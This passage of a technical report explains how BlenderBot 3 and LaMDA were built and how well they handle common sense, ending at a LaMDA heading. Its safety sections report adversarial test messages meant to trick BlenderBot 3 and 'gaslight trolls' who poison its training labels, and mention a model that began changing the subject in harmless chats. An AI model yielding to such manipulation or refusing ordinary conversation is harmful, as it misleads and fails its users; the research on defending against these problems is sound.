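# How BlenderBot 3 and LaMDA were built and what is known of their common sense

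## What is an open-ended dialogue model, and what counts as common sense in conversation?

BlenderBot 3 and LaMDA are open-ended dialogue models, which means language models trained to converse on any topic, with no fixed task to complete. Both converse in writing, mainly in English. Google described LaMDA in a paper in January 2022. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, released BlenderBot 3 in August of that year, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

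This report studies BlenderBot 3 and LaMDA together because a survey of research on common sense in conversation examined both. In *Commonsense Reasoning for Conversational AI*, Richardson and Heck (2023) typed statements that clash with everyday knowledge into the two systems and reported gaps in the common sense of both, though they called these observations preliminary.

### How a language model writes a reply

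A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, split 1.56 trillion words of training text into 2.81 trillion tokens, a little under two per word on average. Given the text so far, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (32,000 for LaMDA) comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

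The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product of many small predictions. Suppose the conversation so far consists of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_m$, which together form the source $S$, and the reply $T$ consists of the tokens $x_{m+1}, \dots, x_N$. Then, in the notation of Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*,

$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}).$$

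This formula gives a reply a high probability if it resembles what people tend to write at that point in a conversation, whether or not the reply is true. Knowledge of the world matters only as far as it helps with the prediction.

A model's parameters are the numbers that turn the input text into these probabilities. Its size is usually measured by how many parameters it has, in millions (M) or billions (B). BlenderBot 3 and LaMDA both use a transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that processes text in layers. In each layer, every token's internal representation takes in information from other tokens. The network calculates how much each token contributes anew for each text, so a word like "it" can draw on a noun from many lines earlier.

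Developers train a model by running real text through it and adjusting its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The first and largest stage, pre-training, uses as much text as they can gather. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples that shapes how the model behaves. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, pre-trained the first BlenderBot on 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit, then fine-tuned it on conversations that display personality, knowledge and empathy. Small models with this fine-tuning could match or beat larger ones without it.

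The probabilities don't determine which token to pick, and the rule for picking one matters a good deal. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked their model Meena "Why do you like the ocean?" under two rules. Beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence, gave variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." The other rule drew several replies at random, in proportion to their probability, and kept the best-scoring one. One reply drawn this way was written as if by a marine biology student who had moved to Hawaii a year before. It reads well, and it shows that the model continues text as a person might, whether or not the details are true of anyone.

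Transformers for dialogue come in two layouts. An encoder-decoder has one stack of layers that processes the conversation and a second that writes the reply using the first stack's output. A decoder-only model has a single stack that handles the conversation and reply as one continuous text. LaMDA is decoder-only. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes models of both kinds. The 3B version (BB3-3B) is an encoder-decoder, while the 30B and 175B versions (BB3-30B and BB3-175B) are built on OPT, Meta's openly documented family of decoder-only models. The pre-training text also differed somewhat, so if BB3-3B and BB3-175B respond differently to the same remark, size is only one possible reason.

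### Talk without a task

Most of the older academic work on dialogue concerned programs built to complete tasks. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that a task-based system uses frames, which are structures that hold the details of what the user wants. Each frame has slots, and each slot accepts a set of possible values. A frame for a flight might have slots for the origin, the destination and the date. If a traveller gives "Tuesday" as the destination, the value does not fit the slot, and the designer can have the program ask again.

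An open-ended model has no such slots. Researchers usually call it an open-domain chatbot, and Adiwardana and colleagues define it as one that can converse on any topic, unlike closed-domain chatbots, which respond to keywords or intents. This freedom creates two problems for common sense. The model has no list of permitted values that would rule out an absurd remark, so any sign of surprise has to come from what it learned in training. The conversation also doesn't end in a booking that would show whether it succeeded, so developers resort to asking people what they think of the replies.

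Skantze and Doğruöz (2023), in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, point out that testers who may talk about anything mostly make small talk. In earlier work they had sorted a sample of Meena's published chats using a scheme of 39 conversation types, including gossip, making plans and breaking bad news. Almost all the chats were small talk, and so were the chats between pairs of Google employees used as the human comparison. This suggests that being told simply to chat narrowed the conversations more than talking to a machine did. People making small talk with a stranger rarely make impossible claims, so high marks from such sessions are weak evidence of how a model responds to a remark that makes no sense.

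### From DialoGPT to BlenderBot 3

A few earlier models led to LaMDA and BlenderBot 3. Microsoft's DialoGPT, from 2019, had up to 762M parameters and was trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. Google's Meena followed in January 2020, with 2.6B parameters (later papers round this to 3B) and 40 billion words of social media conversation as training data. In April 2020 Facebook, as Meta was then called, presented the first BlenderBot, whose largest version had 9.4B parameters. Human judges found it more engaging than Meena in 75% of comparisons. The first BlenderBot had no access to the internet, and *There is no rose without a thorn* (2022), a study of its successor's weaknesses, lists false information and forgotten earlier conversations among its faults. BlenderBot 2, from 2021, was designed to address both without a larger model. According to *Learning New Skills after Deployment*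 (2022), it had 2.7B parameters, plus a separate 400M model that wrote queries for web search. Its long-term memory came from *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (Xu, Szlam and Weston, 2021), which found that models able to summarise and recall past conversations did better over several sessions than the standard designs of the time. LaMDA and BlenderBot 3 were much larger. LaMDA had 137B parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena, and BlenderBot 3 had up to 175B and kept its predecessor's search and memory.

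One argument for this growth came from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The best possible score is 1, and a score of 10 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Adiwardana and colleagues compared many versions of Meena and found that perplexity accounted for most of the variation in how sensible and specific people found the replies ($R^2 = 0.93$). This suggested that better prediction gave better conversation, and larger models predict better. Whether better prediction also gave common sense depends on what the term means.

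### What everyone knows and nobody mentions

Artificial intelligence researchers use "common sense" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it means good judgement. *ConceptNet* (Liu and Singh, 2004) defines commonsense knowledge as the millions of basic facts and understandings that most people possess, such as that a lemon is sour, that you usually have to turn the doorknob before you can open a door, and that a friend may be unhappy with you if you forget their birthday. People assume that everybody knows such things, so they leave them out of what they say and write, and readers have to fill them in. For example, someone who reads "I got fired today" can infer that this is probably bad news without being told.

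The philosopher H. P. Grice supplied the usual explanation for the omission. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that people in conversation normally cooperate and expect one another to follow certain maxims. Two of these tell speakers to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Grice had doubts about the second, since too much information might be merely a waste of time, and a rule of relevance might cover the case anyway. Under either rule, a speaker complaining about lemonade would not first explain that lemons are sour. Grice also listed what hearers rely on to work out an unstated meaning, including background knowledge and the assumption that both parties have it and know that they share it. Speakers can safely leave information out only if that last condition holds.

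People do put some of these facts in writing, if only by implication, so a model that learns from text can acquire them. Vanderwende (2005), in *Volunteers Created the Web*, challenged the idea that common sense is absent from text with the sentence "A bat is the only mammal that can truly fly", which implies that most mammals cannot fly, though its writer did not set out to teach that. Vanderwende wrote patterns to extract such implied facts automatically, and noted that very few of the extracted statements appeared word for word on the web. Everyday facts also affect which words appear together. When she checked Google in January 2005, about 14% as many pages contained both "bird" and "fly" as contained "bird"; for "bird" and "molt" the figure was 0.2%. A program that predicts words from their surroundings can pick up such regularities, so we should expect a large language model to have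 some common sense, but how much it has and how reliable it is remain open questions.

Most commonsense knowledge holds only by default. Liu and Singh note that someone who hates a job may be glad to lose it, and Vanderwende notes that birds often build nests of grass but also use mud or string. A statement that goes against a default may simply be new information, while a commonsense violation conflicts with what nearly everyone knows about the world. The boundary between the two is blurry and depends on context. A big enough fish could swallow a cat, but if a neighbour mentions that her pet fish ate the cat, most people will want to hear more. Vanderwende complained that no evaluation of common sense could be fully satisfactory without a working definition of it, and eighteen years later Richardson and Heck still found no agreed scheme for codifying it.

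Common sense also differs from what two people know because one of them has just said it. The psychologist Herbert Clark, whose theory Skantze and Doğruöz apply to chatbots, used the term common ground for everything that speakers believe they share. Some of it comes from belonging to the same community or from being human, and some from shared experience, including the conversation so far. If a man says that he has been married for five years and later that he met his wife last year, a listener needs both kinds of common ground to see the problem. The listener has to remember the first remark and know that people generally meet before they marry.

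### Holding a fact, using it, objecting

Discussions of common sense in dialogue often treat three separable abilities as one. One of Grice's examples shows how they differ. A driver standing beside a stalled car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner.

The exchange relies on facts that neither speaker mentions, such as that a car needs fuel and that garages (in the British sense) sell it. Holding such a fact means being able to produce it on request, for example when asked where to buy petrol. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tried short commonsense questions on DialoGPT. It replied that water boils at about 212 F and that the sun is bigger than the moon, but when asked which animal has black and white stripes, it answered a black and white striped cat. They concluded that the model could deal with commonsense questions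 "to some extent". That seems fair, but a quiz shows only that the model can produce a fact when asked for it.

In an example from Grice, a driver tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol," and the passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by has to understand the driver's remark as a request for help. The driver has to infer that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell, because otherwise, as Grice observes, the reply would be irrelevant. Both use commonsense facts to interpret what the other says, though nobody asks them to state those facts. A chatbot might correctly answer a quiz question about what garages sell and still respond to the driver with a remark about how enjoyable driving is.

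If the passer-by instead says that a bakery round the corner will fill the tank, the driver's natural response is "A bakery?" He has noticed that the statement conflicts with what he knows, and has said so. Richardson and Heck regard this as ordinary human behaviour, and cite a 1995 argument that dialogue systems must be able to seek clarification to succeed. Besides knowledge and interpretation, this requires the listener to interrupt the conversation and question the other person's statement.

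An objection is also not always the right response. Grice pointed out that an obvious falsehood is often a figure of speech, such as "You are the cream in my coffee", which listeners understand without asking for clarification. Jokes work in a similar way. In one of Meena's published chats, the model wrote that cows go to college, and its human partner responded as the driver did, asking "cows go to college?" Meena went on to describe a cow at Harvard that studied "Bovine sciences", and the human soon agreed that it was a pretty good joke.

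A listener may let an absurd remark pass for several reasons. The driver who says nothing about the bakery may not know what bakeries sell, though this is unlikely. The driver may also not have been paying attention, or may have taken the remark for a slip of the tongue or a joke. When a chatbot carries on after a similar remark, it is at least as hard to tell why.

The developers' own tests did not separate these abilities. Their closest measure of common sense is sensibleness, which Adiwardana and colleagues at Google introduced with Meena and Google kept for LaMDA. It measures whether a reply makes sense in context and doesn't contradict anything said earlier. Adiwardana and colleagues meant it to cover common sense, among other things, but judges rate the model's reply, so a bland reply to an absurd statement can pass. As a check on the measure, they built a trivial program called GenericBot,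 which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges marked 70% of its replies as sensible.

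## How does BlenderBot 3 produce a reply, and how was it trained?

Before replying, BlenderBot 3 writes several short texts that the reply draws on. It may write a search query, copy a passage from a web page or retrieve something the user mentioned earlier. Meta's researchers call each step a module. A single transformer carries out every module except the web search itself. Control codes in the input switch it from one module to the next, and it has learned to associate these codes with particular tasks. The design extends that of SeeKeR, an earlier Meta model of about 3B parameters that also searched the web and wrote out a piece of knowledge before replying.

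### The chain of modules

When a message arrives, the network first decides whether to search and whether to use a memory. For the search decision, it takes in only the latest message and outputs either "do search" or "do not search". For the memory decision, it takes in the latest message and its long-term memory, which is a list of short sentences about the people in the conversation.

If the first decision is to search, the network writes a query based on the whole conversation, and the search engine Mojeek returns a set of documents or snippets. The network then takes in the conversation and these documents and produces a "knowledge response", which is a passage copied from the retrieved text. Shuster and colleagues trained this module only on examples where the right answer was copied word for word from the source, because they wanted to prevent hallucination (false statements that a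 model makes up).

If the second decision is to use memory, the network outputs one of the stored sentences. If the list is too long for the 2,048 tokens that the two larger versions can take in at once, the program samples from it and keeps memories that share keywords with earlier turns. If the network uses neither search nor memory, it extracts an entity from the conversation, usually a name or noun phrase, to give the reply a topic.

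The network then writes the reply from the conversation and any output from the earlier modules. Another module turns the last message into a new memory. In an example from Shuster and colleagues, "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!" becomes "I have a black cat." If a message contains nothing worth storing, the module outputs "no persona".

Suppose a user who once mentioned a fear of heights writes that she is taking her daughter to Coney Island on Saturday and asks about the rides. The outputs in this example are invented, but the steps are real. The network outputs "do search" based on her message, and "access memory" based on the message and the memory list. It writes the query "Coney Island rides". Mojeek returns several pages, and the network copies a sentence from one about the Thunderbolt, a roller coaster. It outputs "I am afraid of heights" from the memory list. With both sentences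 added to the conversation, it replies that the Thunderbolt is famous but she might prefer something closer to the ground. It also stores a new memory, "I have a daughter."

A real conversation about Coney Island went less well, and Shuster and colleagues published it among the model's mistakes. BB3-175B brought up the Thunderbolt roller coaster from a Wikipedia passage, but missed the passage's statement that the ride closed in 1982 and was demolished in 2000. The search and copying worked, but the reply also required the common sense that a demolished roller coaster can't be ridden, and BlenderBot 3 has no separate module for common sense.

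BlenderBot 3 also has no module that checks whether the user's statement is plausible. To train the decision to search, Shuster and colleagues used quiz-style questions as examples of when to search. For three sets of ordinary conversations, they labelled the context "do search" if it contained an entity and "do not search" otherwise. They built the training data for the memory decision in a similar way. So if a neighbour says that her pet fish ate the cat, BlenderBot 3 may well run a search, but probably because the sentence mentions a fish and a cat. The oddness of the claim plays no part in the rule. The memory module learned to output the stored sentence that shared the most words with the next utterance, which is a reasonable way to find something relevant but a poor way to find a contradiction. Any surprise at what the user has said has to come from the final module, working as an ordinary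 language model would.

The public website let users click on a reply to see the query, the chosen document and the copied passage, and to read the memory list. This helps identify which step went wrong, but does not explain why the last step produced the words it did.

### The models underneath

BB3-3B starts from R2C2, the encoder-decoder that Meta also used for SeeKeR. R2C2 was pre-trained on about 100 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, books and news, plus Reddit discussions. BB3-30B and BB3-175B start from OPT, which Zhang, Roller and colleagues (*OPT*, 2022) designed to match the sizes and performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. Few outside researchers could study GPT-3 directly, and the OPT team wanted to give them a model of that size whose parameters they could examine.

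OPT-175B has 96 layers. Each has 96 attention heads, which separately calculate how much the tokens contribute to one another, and the network represents every token as a list of 12,288 numbers. These figures account for almost all of its size. A standard transformer layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ parameters, so 96 layers have

$$96 \times 12 \times 12{,}288^2 \approx 1.74 \times 10^{11},$$

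or 174 billion.

The training text came to roughly 180 billion tokens (800 GB), nearly all in English. It included books, news, Wikipedia, film subtitles, patents, general web pages and Reddit. A Reddit thread branches as people answer different comments, so Zhang and colleagues kept only the longest chain in each thread, which removed about two thirds of the Reddit text. The remaining text reads like a long conversation, and the model seems to have learned a good deal from it. On ConvAI2, a set of chats in which strangers get to know each other, OPT-175B had a perplexity of 10.8 without any fine-tuning, close to the 10.2 of the first BlenderBot, which Meta had fine-tuned on such chats. This surprised the OPT team, so they checked whether the training text contained test conversations. They searched for the first conversation in the set and found no match, and the model did equally well (10.7)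 on an unpublished test set.

The team trained OPT-175B on 992 Nvidia A100 processors, each performing up to 147 trillion operations per second. Their training schedule covered 300 billion tokens, so the model presumably went through parts of the corpus more than once. They don't report the total computation, but a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. At top speed, the processors would need about 25 days. In practice, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts over two months. Training also became unstable several times, and the team returned to a saved copy of the model and continued with smaller adjustments. They estimate the carbon emissions at 75 tons, or about twice that with trial runs, smaller models and downtime.

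OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on most standard benchmarks, several of which test common sense, but it was not ready for use as a chatbot. Given an instruction or a direct question, it tended to write an imaginary dialogue beginning with those words instead of responding to them. It also repeated itself and could get stuck in a loop. Fine-tuning and the rules for picking tokens had to address both faults.

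### What the fine-tuning taught

Shuster and colleagues fine-tuned BlenderBot 3 on about 4 million examples, or 1.13 billion tokens. For the two OPT-based versions, they mixed in 600,000 examples (170 million tokens) of the original pre-training text to keep the training stable. The following shares are calculated from the numbers of tokens and examples they list for each module. The listed tokens add up to 1.10 billion, slightly less than the stated total, and the shares leave out the pre-training text.

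| Task | Tokens | Share of tokens | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying knowledge from retrieved text | 627M | 57% | 31% |
| Writing the final reply | 345M | 31% | 41% |
| Recalling a memory or extracting an entity | 86M | 8% | 4% |
| Writing search queries and new memories | 21M | 2% | 3% |
| Deciding whether to search or use memory | 21M | 2% | 20% |

With the pre-training text included, the share for copying knowledge falls to 49% of tokens, still by far the largest. TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with documents that contain the answers, supplied 281 million tokens for this task, over four fifths as many as all the training for final replies. Measured by number of examples, however, final replies have the largest share. An example of copying averages about 540 tokens, evidently because it includes the retrieved documents, while an example of a final reply averages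 about 220. Even so, a large part of the fine-tuning taught the model to find an answer in a document it was given. This is useful for a chatbot with a search engine, but documents rarely mention what everyone knows.

The conversations used to train final replies came from many sources. In some, crowdworkers played an assigned personality, responded to a partner's feelings or discussed a topic with the help of web pages. In others, they booked flights or ordered food. SaFeRDialogues, a small dataset, contains graceful responses to being told that one has said something offensive. LIGHT, a text adventure game set in a medieval fantasy world, supplied about a quarter of the reply tokens, more than any other source except the multi-session chats. Its players presumably accept many statements that would be absurd elsewhere. Training on LIGHT is unlikely to have taught BlenderBot 3 to question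 absurd statements, but nobody seems to have tested whether it affected how the model responds to them in ordinary conversation.

None of the listed fine-tuning datasets was built to teach common sense, though some surely convey it in passing. The replies in Empathetic Dialogues, for instance, depend on knowing which events make people sad. OPT's pre-training text is a partial exception because it included CC-Stories, a selection of web pages filtered to resemble the stories in Winograd schemas. These are short test sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only with everyday knowledge. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" must mean the trophy. CC-Stories contains only plain stories, however, with no explanation of the common sense they involve.

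Shuster and colleagues trained BB3-175B on 128 A100 processors for a single pass through the data, about 5,600 parameter updates. Repeating the examples made it overfit, meaning that it became too closely tied to them to do well on new ones. The single pass lowered average perplexity on held-out conversations from 8.3 for OPT-175B to 6.2 for BB3-175B, and BB3-30B reached 6.6. The fine-tuning text amounts to less than 0.5% of the 300 billion tokens in OPT's pre-training schedule, so most of the information BB3-175B has about lemons, doorknobs and birthdays must come from pre-training. Fine-tuning mainly affects whether and how the model uses that information in a conversation.

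### Picking the words

For most modules BB3-175B uses greedy decoding, which means that it always takes the most probable token. The final reply needs more variety. A common method is nucleus sampling. The program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group at the top whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and draws one of them at random. BB3-175B uses a variant from 2022 called factual nucleus sampling, which shrinks the group as a sentence goes on. At the $t$-th token of a sentence, the threshold is

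$$p_t = \max(\omega,\ p\,\lambda^{t-1}),$$

with $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$. It starts at 0.9, falls to about 0.59 by the fifth token, and stays at 0.3 from the twelfth. After a full stop it returns to 0.9. The idea is that a sentence can begin in many ways, but once it has begun, a random choice is more likely to turn it into a false statement.

BB3-175B generates only one reply to each message. Shuster and colleagues acknowledge that generating several and choosing the best, as Meena did, can give more humanlike replies, but they decided against it because running a model of this size several times per message is slow. BB3-175B therefore has no other candidate to use if its first reply makes no sense.

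To prevent loops, the program also applies repetition penalties, which lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In the final reply, these penalties cover the words of the conversation as well as those of the reply so far. One penalty subtracts 0.5 from the network's raw score for any word already in the conversation, which divides the odds of that word by about 1.6. A second penalty grows with the number of times the word has appeared. This may have an unintended effect, because people who hear something absurd often repeat the surprising word, as in "A bakery?" or "cows go to college?", and the penalties make the model somewhat less likely to do the same.

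BB3-3B has stricter rules. It uses beam search, but it may not repeat any run of three tokens from the conversation, and its replies must be at least 20 tokens long. It cannot write "cows go to college?" after someone has just said that cows go to college, and it cannot reply with just "A bakery?", though it can still express surprise in other words. The size of the effect on clarifying questions is unknown because Shuster and colleagues did not measure it. But if BlenderBot 3 fails to question an odd remark, the decoding rules may be part of the reason, since they discourage the most natural way of doing so.

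### The safety layer

A separate system on the website checks both the user's messages and the model's replies for offensive or dangerous content. Its main part is a classifier, a transformer trained on three collections of messages people had labelled as safe or unsafe. The system also uses a list of keywords to catch some further cases, and prepared messages for self-harm and medical topics such as covid. If either the user's message or the reply looks unsafe, the system changes the subject instead of showing the model's reply.

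Shuster and colleagues tested the models without this layer on Safety Bench, a suite of tests for conversational models. In one test, a model replies to four kinds of messages, and three automatic tools check its replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that at least one tool flagged as unsafe.

| Model, without filters | Safe messages | Real-world messages | Unsafe messages | Unsafe messages meant to trick the model |
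|---|---|---|---|---|
| First BlenderBot | 2.8 | 15.6 | 26.1 | 16.1 |
| OPT-175B with examples in its input | 6.7 | 13.9 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| BB3-3B | 5.0 | 13.3 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| BB3-175B | 1.1 | 4.4 | 21.7 | 27.8 |

BB3-175B did best on the first three kinds of message but did worse than the first BlenderBot and BB3-3B on messages meant to trick it. Over a quarter of its replies to those messages were unsafe by this count, which explains why Meta added a filter.

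Another test in the suite is closer to common sense because it concerns disagreement. It gives the model hateful statements and counts the replies that contain no negation, on the assumption that such replies tend to agree with the statement. The figure was 76% for OPT-175B without examples, 41% for BB3-175B and 25% for the first BlenderBot. The measure is crude, since a reply can contain "not" and still agree, or disagree without it. But the results suggest that fine-tuning on conversations made OPT more likely to disagree with hateful statements, though BB3-175B still did worse than the much smaller first BlenderBot.

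The filter also makes the model's conversation harder to study. When BlenderBot 3 changes the subject after a strange remark, the language model may have failed to understand it, or the filter may have replaced a good reply. A remark that involves death or injury, as many absurd claims about animals do, might set off the filter by mistake.

### Learning from corrections

Shuster and colleagues explain in a footnote that BlenderBot 3 does not update itself as people talk to it, although their paper's subtitle describes an agent that continually learns. Meta collects conversations and retrains the model in large batches. Telling BlenderBot 3 that fish do not eat cats may add a sentence to its memory, but does not change its parameters.

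Meta's researchers collected a dataset called FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search) to find out which kind of feedback is most useful for retraining. As *Learning New Skills after Deployment* explains, 152 crowdworkers first proposed 1,108 tasks for a chatbot with internet access, such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. Crowdworkers then tried to complete these tasks with several models, in over 14,000 conversations. They marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If it was not, they described the problem in their own words and selected whether it lay in the search query, the use of the search results, or elsewhere. They then corrected it by writing a better query, selecting the relevant part of the results, or writing a better reply. The conversation continued from the correction so that one mistake did not spoil the rest.

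The researchers retrained SeeKeR and BlenderBot 2 on different parts of this feedback and had crowdworkers judge the new versions. SeeKeR gave good responses 49.3% of the time before retraining. Training on corrected final replies alone raised this to 52.2%, and training on corrections to individual modules raised it to 56.7%. BlenderBot 2 improved from 33.2% to 40.3% with the first method and to 42.0% with the second.

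The breakdown of errors suggests why correcting modules worked better. When a chatbot searches for the wrong thing, a corrected query fixes the mistake directly, while a corrected reply doesn't show that the query was at fault. Poor queries accounted for 11.9% of SeeKeR's responses at the start, 11.1% after training on corrected replies and 8.6% after training on corrected modules. BlenderBot 2 gained less because it has no separate step in which it writes out the knowledge it will use. Its queries improved just as much, but its use of the results got slightly worse. The released BlenderBot 3 uses module corrections from FITS, and BB3-175B did better than any of the smaller models on the same tasks. All of these corrections came from small models, so feedback on a small model can help to train a much larger one.

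Feedback on modules helps when there is a module for the skill being taught, but BlenderBot 3 has none for the common-sense skill of noticing that a statement is absurd. A crowdworker who wanted the model to object to such a statement could only mark the final reply as bad and write a better one, which is weaker feedback than correcting a module.

Crowdworkers can mark a reply as good or bad much faster than they can correct it, so it would be useful to learn from such marks too. Ordinary language model training cannot use a bad reply, because it only makes the text it is given more probable. To get around this, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, gave a transformer two heads, or output layers, on top of the same network. The first head is the usual one and gives the probability of each possible next token. The second is a classifier. For each possible token, it estimates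 the probability that adding this token keeps the reply acceptable. When the model writes, it combines the two:

$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\, P_{\text{class}}(y_t = c)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the candidate token, $y_t = c$ means the result belongs to the desired class, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\gamma$ sets the classifier's weight, and at $\gamma = 0$ the model is an ordinary language model.

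Suppose a speaker has said she hates sports, and the model has begun a sentence for her with "I love". The language model head might give "sports" a probability of 0.5 and "music" 0.2. If the classifier head gives them 0.1 and 0.9, then with $\gamma = 1$ the products are 0.05 and 0.18, and "music" becomes 3.6 times as likely as "sports". This correction happens before the model writes the wrong word, whereas ranking finished replies can only help if at least one of them is good.

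Arora and colleagues tested DIRECTOR on contradictions, using a 400M version of BlenderBot and a dataset in which people had labelled replies that contradicted something said earlier. A separate classifier judged 77% of the original model's replies free of contradiction, and 92% of its replies with DIRECTOR. On FITS, DIRECTOR used the good and bad marks to train the classifier head and the module corrections to train the language model head. This gave the best result for SeeKeR, with 59.1% good responses, up from 49.3% for the original. The released BlenderBot 3 does not include DIRECTOR. In principle, the method could also discourage replies that accept an absurd statement, if people labelled enough examples.

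Another Meta study, *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), tried to make better use of the comments people write about bad replies. It used satisfaction classifiers, which estimate whether a user was happy with a reply, and reply correctors, which turn a criticised reply into a better one that can serve as a training example. To imitate a real deployment, in which most users leave no ratings, the study kept the ratings and the corrected replies for only a fifth of the responses in the FITS training data.

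### Filtering out hostile users

Unlike crowdworkers, members of the public may have no reason to give honest feedback, and some will try to teach a chatbot to misbehave. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a test of how well a program can learn under these conditions. The program must classify messages as safe or unsafe after training on 200 labelled examples from simulated users, who contribute about ten each. Half the users are helpers, who label correctly, and half are trolls, who give the wrong label 80% of the time in the main version of the test.

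With data from helpers only, the classifier had an error rate of 4%. Adding data from trolls without any protection raised this to 31%. The best filter reduced it to 12%, while removing every troll example reduced it to 8%. The filter splits the data into parts and trains a model on all but one of them. The model predicts the labels in the remaining part, and the program counts how often each user disagrees with the predictions. It discards everything from users who disagree too often, then removes the remaining examples that conflict with the predictions. Looking at all of a user's labels helps because a single odd label may be a mistake, but someone with eight odd labels out of ten is probably a troll.

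The filter fails against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who write only unsafe messages that are hard to detect and label them all as safe. Against these trolls, the filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. This is probably because the training data contain so many unsafe messages labelled safe that the model learns to agree with the trolls, and the filter then throws out helpers who labelled such messages correctly. Ju and colleagues note that messages from the public arrive without labels from their writers. If a program treats them all as acceptable by default, hostile ones have the same effect as a gaslight troll's. In a smaller test on real BlenderBot 3 conversations, methods that consider a user's messages together still detected bad messages better than methods that look at one message at a time.

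### BlenderBot 3x

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, June 2023) describes BlenderBot 3x, a version of the 175B model that Meta retrained on data from the public website. The interactions were "organic" because users came by choice and were not paid. They held over 353,000 conversations with BlenderBot 3 and left more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. The researchers used the conversations up to mid-November 2022 for their experiments.

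Adding all this text to the training data did not help much. In experiments with the 3B model, an automatic judge rated 83.3% of replies as good before this training. Training on everything users had written lowered the share to 79.0%, and training on everything the chatbot had written raised it only to 84.2%. Many of the messages were bad, and ordinary training teaches a model to imitate bad messages as much as good ones.

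The automatic judge that made the data useful is a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people would call a reply good or bad. The researchers trained one version on 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users, and it agreed with careful human labels 80.7% of the time. A version trained on only 23,000 labels from crowdworkers reached 88.8%, so one crowdworker label was evidently as useful as several user reactions. The researchers then had the reward model label all of the chatbot's replies and trained the dialogue model on the results. They used ordinary training for good replies and a method called Cringe loss for bad ones. For each token of a bad reply, Cringe loss draws an alternative from the tokens to which the model gives a high probability, and adjusts the parameters to favour that alternative. The 3B model's score from the reward model rose to 90.4%, and to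 94.5% after a second round of training on its own new replies. These figures alone would prove little, because the same reward model labelled the training data and scored the results.

For the 175B model, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers rate replies from BlenderBot 3 and BlenderBot 3x in the same 213 conversations, none of which contained unsafe content. The crowdworkers rated 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies as good, compared with 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's after three rounds of training. The share of replies that ignored the user's last message fell from 3.6% to 0.9%, and the share that were off topic fell from 3.2% to 1.0%. The share that were nonsensical, the category nearest to common sense, rose from 4.6% to 6.0% after the first round, then fell to 2.5% after the third. Members of the public, however, marked 0.52% of BlenderBot 3x's messages as nonsensical, compared with 0.38% of BlenderBot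 3's, though they marked so few messages that the difference may be chance.

These ratings also have the same weakness as sensibleness scores. People could easily give a thumbs-up to a cheerful question about the fish that ate the cat, and training with the reward model would then make the chatbot write more like it. Adding existing public datasets didn't help either, even though they included the one with labelled contradictions that Arora and colleagues had used, which BlenderBot 3 had not trained on. With that dataset and three others added, the 3B model scored 82.9%, slightly lower than before. Xu and colleagues suspect that the conversations in these datasets were too unlike the ones people had on the website.

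The underlying model also mattered. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama, a newer family of Meta models, on the same tasks as BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers rated 72.3% of the 30B version's replies and 75.8% of the 65B version's as good, compared with 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's. The Llama models were smaller, but the researchers also point out that Llama's pre-training text, unlike OPT's, had no particular focus on dialogue.

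The website's data also improved the safety layer. On unsafe messages from the website, the original classifier had an F1 score of 51 out of 100, and the retrained one had 98. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the old classifier had already missed any unsafe reply that reached a user.

The researchers also tried to make the 3B model safe without a filter by training it to respond to unsafe conversations with a fixed suggestion to talk about something else. The model then began to change the subject in harmless conversations too, and the reward model classed only 39.7% of its replies as acceptable. They fixed this by varying the wording of the suggestion and adding examples of harmless conversations in which changing the subject was wrong. The share of acceptable replies returned to 90.4%, and in the most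 hostile conversations 99.6% of replies were safe, compared with 64.2% for the original 3B model. Training a chatbot to question absurd remarks would probably require examples of both remarks it should question and remarks it should not, since a model trained only on examples that reward objections might start questioning jokes, figures of speech and ordinary news.

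## How does LaMDA produce a reply, and how was it trained?

LaMDA writes several candidate replies to each message, removes any that it rates as unsafe, checks factual claims against outside sources and sends the reply with the best rating. As in BlenderBot 3, a single transformer writes the candidates, rates them, composes search queries and rewrites the draft. Only the search system, the calculator and the translator are separate.

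### The network and its size

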